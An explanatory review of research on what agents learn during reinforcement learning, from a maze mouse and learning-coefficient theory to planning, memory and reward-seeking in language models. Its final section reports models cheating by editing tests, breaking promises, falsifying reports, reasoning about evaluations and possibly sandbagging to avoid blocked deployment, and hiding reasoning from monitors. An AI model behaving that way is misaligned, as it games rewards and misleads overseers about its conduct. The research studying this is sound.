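Agents with a higher discount factor did take longer to stop drifting. Elliott and colleagues found that a simple formula gave the number of updates to within about 9%:

updates ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

With α = 0.6, this gives about 740 updates for γ = 0.97, 990 for γ = 0.98 and 1,740 for γ = 0.99.

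The formula also shows that drifting lasts longer when α is larger, meaning that the cheese is in the corner less often. The January version argues instead that a larger α should increase the incentive to stop drifting. The formula makes sense if much of the benefit of walking directly to the corner comes from episodes with the cheese there.

Some combinations of α and γ changed which stages appeared. In the January experiments with α = 0.68 and γ = 0.99, some agents went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese, so a strategy that appears in one set of runs is not a necessary step towards the next. With α = 0.47 and the same γ, some agents were still not seeking the cheese after 5 billion steps.

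### Measuring the complexity of a policy

The theory of why an agent learns the worse strategies first starts from the idea that they are simpler. Counting weights can't show this, because the network has the same number throughout training. The researchers instead used the local learning coefficient (LLC), which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced for networks trained on fixed data.

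The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set. Take a trained network and allow its regret to rise by at most a small amount ε. Some of the nearby weight settings stay within this tolerance, and together they fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the exact formula has an additional logarithmic factor.)

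Two examples with two weights show what the exponent λ means. If the regret is w₁² + w₂², the settings within tolerance ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the regret is w₁²w₂⁴, then λ = 1/4. Dividing the tolerance by 16 divides the area by 16 in the first example, but only by about 2 in the second. The second example has a much larger area of near-minimal regret because either weight can change freely while the other is zero.

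Lau and colleagues also express the LLC in terms of information. When the tolerance is already small, halving it means that specifying the weights takes about λ more bits. A policy with a low LLC is simple in this sense, because many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well. Drifting should have a low LLC, since the network only has to ignore its input. To seek the cheese, the network must compare the positions of the mouse and the cheese in every arrangement, so more of its weights have to be right.

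### Why a worse policy can win

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which is different from an agent trained by gradient updates. A Bayesian learner doesn't have a single set of weights. It starts with a degree of belief in every possible setting and revises those beliefs as it sees more episodes. After n episodes, its belief in a setting w is proportional to

φ(w) e^(−n G_n(w))

where φ(w) is the initial belief and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret from those episodes. Other policies may have produced the episodes, so the estimate gives more weight to those that the policy under consideration would be more likely to produce.

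To find how much belief a strategy attracts, we have to add up the belief in all the settings around it. Suppose the best of them has regret G. Its neighbours keep most of their weight if their extra regret is below about 1/n, and by the definition of the LLC their volume is roughly (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). The free energy F is the negative logarithm of this total:

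F ≈ nG + λ log n

Lower free energy means more belief. Regret raises the first term of the formula, and complexity raises the second. Sumio Watanabe proved this kind of formula for ordinary statistical models as part of singular learning theory, which deals with models where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Elliott and colleagues proved a version for reinforcement learning, under conditions that hold, for example, when nothing in the environment happens by chance and the network can represent a perfect policy.

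Now compare a simple strategy, with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, with a complex one that has lower regret G₂ and higher complexity λ₂. Their free energies are equal when

nG₁ + λ₁ log n = nG₂ + λ₂ log n

Collecting the terms gives n(G₁ − G₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n. With δG for the difference in regret and δλ for the difference in complexity, the learner switches at the number of episodes n* for which

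n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Suppose the complex strategy's LLC is 10 higher and its regret is 0.05 lower. Then n*/log n* = 200, and with natural logarithms n* is about 1,460. The equation also has a solution just above n = 1, but it has no meaning here because the formula holds only for large n. If the difference in regret is half as large, the switch comes at about 3,230 episodes, because a smaller advantage takes more evidence to justify the same extra complexity.

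The switch is abrupt because belief depends exponentially on free energy. In the first example, ignoring smaller terms in the formula, the odds are about 800 to 1 for the simple strategy after 1,300 episodes and about 500 to 1 for the complex one after 1,600. Before the switch, the learner prefers the strategy with higher regret, but this isn't a failure of optimisation. The researchers suggest that an agent could settle on an unintended objective for the same reason, if the intended one is more complex and earns only slightly more reward.

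### How the researchers estimated the LLC

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with so many weights. The researchers instead disturbed each checkpoint and measured how much worse it became. Starting from the saved weights, a sampling procedure took thousands of small steps. Each step combined a push towards lower regret, a pull back towards the saved weights and some random noise. The estimate is

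λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of the sampled networks − regret of the checkpoint)

where nβ is a constant that the researchers set to 1,000. If small changes barely affect the policy, the average regret rises only a little and the estimate is low.

They ran this procedure five times for each checkpoint, with 6,000 steps each time. That took about five hours on a graphics processor, longer than the whole training run that produced the checkpoint. They also had to tune the procedure carefully, because with poor settings the sampler can train the network further, drift to policies too bad to be useful, or stay so close to the checkpoint that noise hides any difference.

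Lau and colleagues tested a similar estimator on deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known from theory, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. The true value is unknown for most other networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that share most of their settings.

That advice matters here because the LLC is defined for vanishingly small increases in regret, and the increase in the cheese stage is large. The average estimate of 329 means that the sampled networks had 0.33 more regret than the checkpoint, in a game where a perfect mouse earns only 0.86. The estimates are probably best treated as a measure of how easily a policy breaks.

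### Opposing staircases

When the mouse changed strategy, its regret fell sharply and its estimated LLC rose sharply, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The LLC estimate was 28.4 ± 5.7 while the mouse drifted. It averaged 126 when the mouse went to the corner via the cheese, and 329 when it went straight to the cheese. The January experiments, which used different settings, gave averages of 31, 107 and 562. The order was the same but the value for the cheese stage was much higher, which is another reason to rely on the order of the stages rather than the exact values.

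The LLC would add little information if it were just the regret curve inverted. The researchers tested whether the two were linearly related, in which case the LLC would rise by the same amount per unit drop in regret at each change of strategy. Across the 23 runs with all three main stages, it did not (p ≈ 0.0001). This rules out a linear relationship but not a curved one.

The end of training gives better evidence that the LLC tracks something else. The LLC estimate gradually declined during the corner and cheese stages, although the mouse's behaviour and regret hardly changed. The researchers interpret this decline as a shift to simpler representations of the same policy. Consistent with this, Lau and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with larger update steps or smaller batches had lower LLCs, even when their training errors were all close to zero.

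The decline may instead be due to the overall size of the network's weights, which grew steadily throughout training. If the gap between the network's scores for its chosen moves and the alternatives also grew, the same amount of random noise would change fewer moves, and the estimate would fall even if the policy became no simpler. Repeating the estimates with noise scaled to the size of the weights would help distinguish these explanations.

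The researchers also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. There, a mouse that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese both play perfectly, so they have the same regret. The estimate still often jumped or changed trend when the mouse began to seek the cheese. If this result is reliable, the LLC could reveal a change of objective without any test in which the two objectives conflict.

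However, these estimates varied so much that it would be risky to judge a single agent's objective from them. In the January experiments, they averaged 103 for mice that sought the corner and 246 for mice that sought the cheese, with a standard deviation of 149 in the second group. The January abstract highlights this result, but the revised version's conclusion doesn't mention it, and an appendix notes the much higher variance.

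### From the Bayesian learner to the trained agent

The staircases match the theory's prediction that a learner should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. But the theorem is about Bayesian learning, and the mouse learned by gradient updates. Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between the two an open problem.

They rely on a hypothesis from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), which studied a small network trained on fixed data. The hypothesis is that when gradient training jumps from one plateau to another, a Bayesian learner would also switch between the same two solutions at some amount of data. Such a switch is possible only if the LLC rises, so a fall would have counted against the hypothesis. A rise is weaker evidence in its favour, since under almost any account of learning the mouse would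 learn an easy strategy before a hard one.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) partly links gradient training to Bayesian learning by describing the state that training settles into locally as a modified form of Bayesian belief. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) presents a more sceptical view, that there is little reason in advance to expect gradient methods to prefer the simple solutions that Bayesian learning favours.

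The timing doesn't match the switching formula if n is the number of episodes the agent has seen. Going from the corner to the cheese raises the estimated LLC by about 203 and lowers the regret by about 0.37. Putting these numbers into the formula gives n* ≈ 4,600. The agent trains on 9,600 games in parallel, so it passes that number in its first update, yet it takes about 990 updates just to stop drifting. The LLC estimates are too rough for an exact prediction, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more to explain the gap.

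The effect of the discount factor fits the theory better. A higher γ reduces the advantage of walking directly to the corner, which should delay the switch, and it did. But ordinary gradient training would produce the same delay, because a smaller difference in reward gives a weaker gradient towards the better policy.

Two technical conditions may also fail. The theorem requires a network built from smooth functions, but this network uses rectified linear units, which have a sharp bend at zero. The theory also treats each strategy as a local minimum of regret, where no small change to the weights would improve the policy. The mouse eventually leaves the drifting and corner strategies through small updates, so those strategies may lie on nearly flat slopes instead of at true minima.

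The game is also far from open-ended. The mouse sees everything and can play perfectly by moving towards the cheese at each step, so it needs neither memory nor planning. The researchers could label its objectives because they knew every plausible strategy in advance. They hope to apply the method to more complex agents, including language models, whose plausible strategies nobody can fully list. A modest next step would be to use the original mazes, where finding the cheese takes more than comparing two positions, and check whether the LLC still rises when the mouse stops heading for the corner.

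## Language models: planning and memory over the course of RL training

The mouse's network began with random weights, so everything it could do at the end came from reinforcement learning (RL). A language model has already learned, before RL starts, to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including worked solutions, computer programs and people's accounts of their plans. If it plans or keeps notes after RL, it may have learned to do so during RL, or it may already have been able to and now just does so more often.

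A language model can play a game fairly well before any training on it. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Craftax, the game ForageWorld is based on, without training them on it. In a single exploratory episode, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward. Software around the model helped by keeping a compact record of its plans, landmarks and recent actions.

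### Text as both state and action

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning terms apply to a language model. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is usually 1, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning before it is short or long.

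Everything a language model writes can influence what it writes next, so its text can hold plans and memories that the Sokoban agent had to keep in its hidden state. Researchers can read this text without a probe, although it does not always reflect what determines the model's choices.

Several of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each problem, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

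A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. If every answer in the group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is 7.7% for p = 1% but 0.08% for p = 0.01%. RL therefore depends heavily on what the model can already do occasionally.

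### Planning tokens and execution tokens

*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows eight models during RL training on mathematics problems. It divides the models' text into planning tokens, which direct the solution ("let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which carry it out ("so we add 5 to both sides").

To find planning tokens automatically, they looked for phrases that recur across many solutions:

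1. They extracted every run of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions.
2. They grouped phrases with similar meanings.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

Every token in one of these phrases counts as planning, and everything else counts as execution.

The resulting list includes "the plan is to" and "let's backtrack", but also "but", "so", "now" and "okay". These single words are too short to have come from the procedure as described, and they often only connect two sentences. Removing a random 30% of the phrases left the main results much the same, so they don't depend on a few entries. But this doesn't show that the phrases mark planning. Even "let's try a different approach" doesn't meet the definition of planning used for Sokoban, because a model can write it without predicting where either approach would lead.

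The researchers tracked two measures of certainty, perplexity and token entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its tokens, so a model that gives each token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

They also tracked the variety of the planning phrases, which they call semantic entropy. It uses the same formula as occupancy entropy in ForageWorld, but replaces each tile's share of the agent's time with each phrase's share of all the planning phrases. Semantic entropy can rise while token entropy falls, because a model might be almost certain which phrase to write in each situation and still use many different phrases across a set of problems. A final measure, conditional entropy, is the variety of the steps that follow a given planning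 phrase.

### The two-phase account

Early in training, the perplexity of execution tokens dropped sharply and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret this phase as the model learning to calculate and format its work reliably. One arithmetic slip can spoil an otherwise good solution, so training strongly favors eliminating such mistakes.

In the second phase, semantic entropy rose steadily, along with accuracy and answer length. Conditional entropy stayed roughly level, which suggests the model was not finding more varied ways to carry out each step. The researchers conclude that better strategic planning drives most of the later gains.

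The order is plausible, but the phases overlap, and phrase variety is only correlated with accuracy. A model that learns to check its work will write longer answers with more phrases such as "wait" and "let me verify". It may become more accurate by catching arithmetic mistakes, without choosing better strategies.

To examine strategy more directly, the researchers asked GPT-4o, another language model, to classify the cause of each failed solution. Strategic errors fell more than other errors in every model they show. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, the other errors did not fall at all, which is hard to reconcile with an early phase of improving execution. The researchers suggest that better execution could not produce correct answers while the strategy was still wrong. The classification may also hide progress, because GPT-4o gave each failure only one cause. When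 a model corrects its strategy, a later calculation error can become the new cause of failure.

The pattern also varied between models. The first phase was brief or absent in several models that had already received extra training, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Base became more reliable at execution but did not start using more varied strategies, and its performance stalled and eventually declined. A Llama model previously trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's models used increasingly varied strategies from the start.

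Wang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary Llama model settled on simple reasoning patterns too early. It may also have solved too few problems to learn from. They had to filter the training problems for the instruction-tuned version of Llama because so many groups of answers gave no learning signal.

### HICRA as a test of the account

If planning limits later progress, giving planning tokens more weight in training should help. Wang and colleagues tested this with a method called HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), which changes the advantage of each planning token to

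A′ = A + 0.2 |A|

HICRA rewards planning tokens more when the answer is right and penalises them less when it is wrong. For example, it raises a planning token's advantage from 0.5 to 0.6 in a successful answer and from −0.5 to −0.4 in a failed one. Execution tokens keep their original advantage.

| Model | AIME 2024: before RL / GRPO / HICRA | MATH-500: before RL / GRPO / HICRA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.4% / 68.5% / 73.1% | 94.6% / 96.2% / 97.2% |
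| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.4% / 24.9% / 31.0% | 63.8% / 83.0% / 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 3.5% / 16.3% / 18.8% | 55.6% / 77.6% / 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.2% / 8.9% / 8.3% | 50.2% / 53.0% / 54.8% |

HICRA scored higher than GRPO in 27 of 30 comparisons on text-only tests. Many of the gains were small, and the results for Llama were mixed. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6-point gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct means it solved about 1.4 more problems on average. ORZ, an existing training recipe that gives planning tokens no extra weight, has exactly the same scores as HICRA for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the six tests, which may be a copying error.

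In another experiment, rewarding unpredictability in every token raised token entropy and made answers longer, but accuracy stagnated. This counts against the idea that any extra exploration helps. It doesn't show that HICRA's benefit comes from planning, since HICRA also makes the updates more positive overall. Giving the same boost to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens would separate the two effects.

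### A version in which every step can be checked

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (July 2026) found a similar order of learning in a setting where software can classify every step. They trained a small language model from scratch on a string-rewriting puzzle. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The pretraining data contained only chains of single steps like these.

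During RL, the model earned a reward for ending on the right symbol. At first, its successful solutions consisted mostly of single steps. Around iteration 5,000, it began to use valid shortcuts more often, such as going from "bae" straight to "a", and by about iteration 12,500 these outnumbered single steps. Shortcuts that combined two independent steps became common later. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts it had found earlier.

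This supports the idea that models first become reliable at basic steps and later combine them. But the shortcuts are compressed procedures rather than plans. They also make solutions shorter, whereas the models in the mathematics study wrote longer answers as they improved. The researchers limited each solution to 256 tokens and made 40% of the training problems too long to solve one step at a time, so the later phase partly reflects the task's design.

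### Plans that the model writes out and checks

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) gives better evidence of planning because its agent, Agima, draws the board that would result from a proposed Sokoban move and uses that picture to choose the next move. Before RL, separate versions of Agima were trained on different kinds of examples. The simplest examples followed a single plan, while others also included rejecting bad moves or comparing two complete plans.

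One version of Agima had trained only on single plans for puzzles with two boxes. In a test with four boxes, where it got a view of the actual board after every fifth move, it solved 40% of the puzzles. A version that had learned to predict moves without drawing the results solved 2%. Replacing Agima's pictures of predicted boards with blank ones reduced its success to 1%, and replacing them with copies of the last real board reduced it to 0%. Blank pictures could disrupt the agent simply because they are unfamiliar, but the two results together suggest that the predicted boards guide its moves.

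The agent had learned the components of planning from examples. RL then taught it to be more selective about when to look ahead, using only success or failure as feedback. When comparing complete plans, it learned to imagine one first and consider another only if it predicted that the first would fail, a format that was not in its training examples. When checking individual moves, it tried more alternatives, and increasingly did so at points where a wrong move could make the puzzle unsolvable.

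### MEM1: learning to keep a short working memory

Language models can usually look back at everything in their current context, so they can succeed at a long task without deciding what to remember. In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia has to make that decision. At each turn, it writes a short internal state that combines its reasoning with what it has learned so far, then either searches again or answers. The software then deletes the older text, so the agent keeps facts from earlier searches only if it copies them into its new state.

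The prompt tells the agent to keep this running summary, so the agent did not invent the practice during RL, but it had to learn to do it well. The trained agent answered an average of 0.71 out of two questions correctly, compared with 0.26 for an instruction-tuned model of the same size with the same prompt and deletions but without this RL.

During training, each task combined two questions, and the agent earned a point for each correct answer. Incorrectly formatted answers scored zero. The researchers tracked the reward, the share of valid actions, the number of valid searches and the entropy of the policy.

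| Training steps | What the measurements show | What the researchers infer |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | Low reward, high entropy, about 0.55 of actions valid | Little skill, largely undirected behaviour |
| 50 to about 150 | More valid actions and higher reward, then a sharp fall in searches | The agent learns the format, then favours compliance over content |
| 150–200 | Still more valid actions, few searches, slower reward growth, flattening entropy | Well-formatted but poorly informed answers |
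| 200–250 | More searches and faster reward growth | The agent gathers more information |
| After 250 | A sharp drop in entropy | The agent settles on a consistent policy |

Around step 150, the agent was earning more reward while searching less. It had less to remember at that point, so its higher reward is poor evidence of better memory. It may have answered some questions from what it had learned in pretraining. The reward curve alone doesn't show the drop in searches, and because reward rises both before step 150 and after step 200, the whole rise could be mistaken for steadily improving research.

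Entropy fell after step 250, which shows that the agent was becoming more consistent. Rising reward alone wouldn't establish this. Zhou and colleagues interpret the earlier plateau in entropy as a search for new strategies, but it shows only that the agent's choices had stopped becoming more predictable.

They also trained an agent with an explicit penalty for formatting errors. It improved faster at first but finished with a score of 0.47, compared with 0.71 without the penalty, and its maximum context length was shorter. It learned the format sooner, but the later gains did not come any earlier. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring better ways to reason.

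The agent's memory also worked on longer tasks than those it had trained on. With 16 questions at once, its context peaked at about 1,040 tokens, compared with 3,840 for a model twice its size that kept all its text. The agent answered only 1.97 of the 16 questions correctly, but this was more than the larger model's 0.57.

The training curves don't directly measure what the agent remembered. But its internal state is text, so an experimenter could edit a fact in it at each checkpoint and see when in training the final answer starts to reflect the edit.

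### Files as memory in long tasks

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, measured memory use more directly during RL. They trained Qwen3.5-4B in four interactive environments:

- **Shop:** make six linked purchases for a customer, with the transcript cleared between sessions.
- **Coding:** repair software until it passes a set of tests.
- **DeepResearch:** gather evidence from a collection of documents and answer a question.
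- **AutoResearch:** build and improve machine-learning models.

The agent can create, search and edit files with ordinary computer commands. The files last for the whole episode, while the text in its context does not. Before the software replaces the context, the agent must update a short file about its current work. It can also keep other notes. Training ran for 200 updates of 64 episodes each, and the reward depended only on the task.

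The agent stored information, later retrieved it and then used it in 8.0% of episodes in the first quarter of training and 20.9% in the last. These figures exclude the compulsory file. By the end of training, the agent solved an average of 54.4% of test tasks across the four environments, up from 17.4% before RL.

The rate of completed chains is better evidence of memory use than a count of saved files, because the agent has to return to saved information to complete a chain. But the rate could also rise because episodes became longer, giving the agent more chances to complete one. Dividing by the number of context replacements would account for that. Averages over quarters of the run are too coarse to show when the increase began.

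Many successes don't seem to have required voluntary notes. The comparison agent AgeMem had special memory tools instead of files, but it tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses during training and never completed a chain. Yet it solved 26.6% of the coding tasks, the same share as the agent with files. The agent with files did better in the other three environments. Another agent learned to summarise its context and solved 97.5% of the shopping tasks, slightly more than the agent with files. Luo and colleagues attribute their agent's gains both to training it on its memory actions and to the notes beyond the compulsory file.

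They also measured how probable each kind of memory action was under the model before RL. The average surprisal of file actions ranged from 0.076 to 1.193 nats per token, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 93% and 30%. The special tools had higher surprisal for every purpose they compared. Renaming the file tool made almost no difference, so a familiar name doesn't explain the gap. The model had seen a lot of code in pretraining, and RL seems to have built on habits it learned there.

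An agent can change how often it accepts or rejects memories with little effect on its success. *MemHarness* (2026) trained agents to decide whether memories of earlier situations applied to the current one. The agents rejected 8.7% of the memories in ALFWorld, a text world of household tasks, and 56.0% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Attaching a random original situation to each memory made the agents reject more of them, but success in ALFWorld fell only from 85.2% to 84.3%.

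### New abilities or greater use of old ones

One way to look for a new ability is to give the original model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds c times in n attempts, researchers estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If RL only makes a model more reliable, its advantage should shrink as k grows, because the original model eventually finds the same solutions. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern for mathematics in 2025.

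By contrast, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that RL expanded what an agent could do on questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. On a single attempt, the RL-trained agent was slightly less accurate than the original (33.5% against 36.3%), but with 64 attempts at each question, it solved 81 of 100 and the original solved 77.

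The evidence for this is thin. The trained agent solved five questions that the original model never solved, but never solved one that the original did. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Also, a question that the original model answers correctly in 1% of attempts would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time. The paper's own analysis suggests that RL shifted probability between existing strategies.

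The string puzzle provides stronger evidence that RL can teach a model something new. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest problems, and it solved none. After RL, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. In another experiment, on simplifying logic circuits, a trained Qwen3-4B correctly used a type of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

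Even these abilities depended on pretraining. When the string model's pretraining included about as many reducing steps but fewer of them in a row, RL did not produce the same growth in shortcuts. The model needed experience linking steps before it could learn to compress them. The complete procedure can reasonably be called new, although its parts were not.

For memory, the evidence points more towards RL increasing the use of an existing ability. The file-using agent already completed some chains in the first quarter of training, and RL changed its weights very little. AgeMem used its special tools in about 0.02% of responses, so RL had almost no successful examples to reinforce.

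## Language models: tracking what they aim for during RL training

An agent's objective is easiest to identify when it conflicts with another, as when the mouse had to choose between the corner and the cheese. Language models rarely face such a clear choice during RL. Suppose an automated grader rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests. The model may be trying to write what the user wants or to satisfy the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both objectives lead to the same code and reward.

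*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without seeking it in this sense, because training can build habits that score well even if the model never represents a grader. The definition applies whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

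### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The simplest way to test what a model aims for would be to tell it in its prompt what the grader wants, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, a model sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model to predict the text of thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treat some claim as fact. These documents describe what the grader or the users prefer but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

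Changing one belief at a time did not work. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might adopt the grader's preference because it assumes users share that preference.

The final design therefore puts two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants lists built with Python's compact "comprehensions" while users want ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If R₁ and R₂ are the shares of solutions in which the first and second copies use comprehensions, the measure is

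gap = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means the choice of style followed the grader. The logarithms put rates near 0% or 100%, which have little room to move, on the same scale as rates near 50%.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please one authority each: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to the original model's lean towards the grader and to weaker training of that version. The size of a single gap is therefore hard to interpret, but a change in the gap between checkpoints is more reliable because any bias in the documents is the same at each one.

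Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. Both had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

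### How o3 changed during one run

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from the RL run that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning and coding skills, before any safety training. They compared four authorities in pairs, namely the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. The regulation served as a control because the model had little reason to follow it. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies to cover six pairs of authorities, three choices of coding style and two directions for each belief.

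The gap in favour of the grader over users, the leadership and EU law grew during the run, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task involving keeping a promise. It was smaller and less certain on realistic programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

The rise may have occurred simply because later checkpoints learned the documents better. If the model had always favoured the grader and treated users and leadership alike, better recall would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. The EU regulation helps test this explanation, because if the model cared more about users than about an obscure law, better recall should have widened the gap between those two as well. The researchers considered this explanation, longer reasoning and several others,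 and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

They also tested a choice with higher stakes than coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but keeping the promise interferes with finishing the task. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while the leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Ratio of the odds |
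|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise far more often, even though the same documents said the leadership preferred task completion. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap was also small early and large late in a second task, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report.

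These results show the direction of change but not when it began. The honesty tests compare only two checkpoints, and all the evidence about change over training comes from a single run of one model family. Finetuning also creates a new model each time, and the researchers did not check broadly for unintended changes in its behaviour.

### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI studied the same o3 run through the model's written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), they define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to repair software might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. This counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the tests or doesn't decide whether it is in training, an evaluation or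 real use.

The researchers used an automated monitor to measure the share of samples in which the model's reasoning contained metagaming. They also measured a narrower category, in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. In alignment tests, the share in this category rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run, although the training included no such tests. It stayed at zero in tests of ability, so the model had not begun to mention alignment tests everywhere. Metagaming as a whole increased in both kinds of test.

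In the task about falsifying reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The rise is therefore unlikely to have occurred simply because the model wrote more and had more chances to mention a grader.

How much the model reasoned about being evaluated also depended on its incentives. In one test, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a possible reason to do badly on purpose. The model reasoned about the evaluation considerably more as training went on. There was no such increase when the researchers said that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment.

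As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the story, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. Counting a fixed list of obvious words such as "grader" and "reward" would have missed part of the rise in these references and might have dated it wrongly.

More metagaming did not always mean worse behaviour. In a task where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it increasingly wrote about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated with no significant net change. Metagaming did show in the model's behaviour elsewhere, as it searched its environment more often later in training for a grader it assumed was there.

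### When written reasoning stops being a good measure

The model was trained further between the end of this run and its release as o3. Over that period, metagaming in the report-falsification task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI suggests that the model may have learned to be honest for the intended reasons, or that it may have stopped writing about the grader while still taking it into account. But in the test where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

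OpenAI also warns that training against a model's written reasoning may make the model better at avoiding detection. If so, the model could mention a behaviour less often in its reasoning without changing the behaviour itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes 250 shortcuts in 1,000 attempts and openly discusses 200 of them. After its developers penalise it for discussing shortcuts, it still takes 250 but discusses only 50. A count based on the written reasoning would show a 75% drop in shortcuts, even though the model takes as many as before and now leaves 200 unmentioned instead of 50. Counts of planning tokens can mislead in the same way, since a model can change which phrases it writes without changing how it solves problems.

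A model's reasoning may also omit the reasons for its behaviour even when training hasn't penalised that reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, trained a Qwen model on tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, the model earned reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The model learned to treat trusting and sceptical users differently, yet its reasoning rarely explained why.

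The researchers chose tricks that a model can carry out without writing anything down, so their result may not extend to strategies that need many steps of reasoning. For comparison, they kept the model's weights fixed and had another language model repeatedly revise the first model's instructions to earn more reward. The instructions that led to frequent cheating often described in plain words how to cheat.

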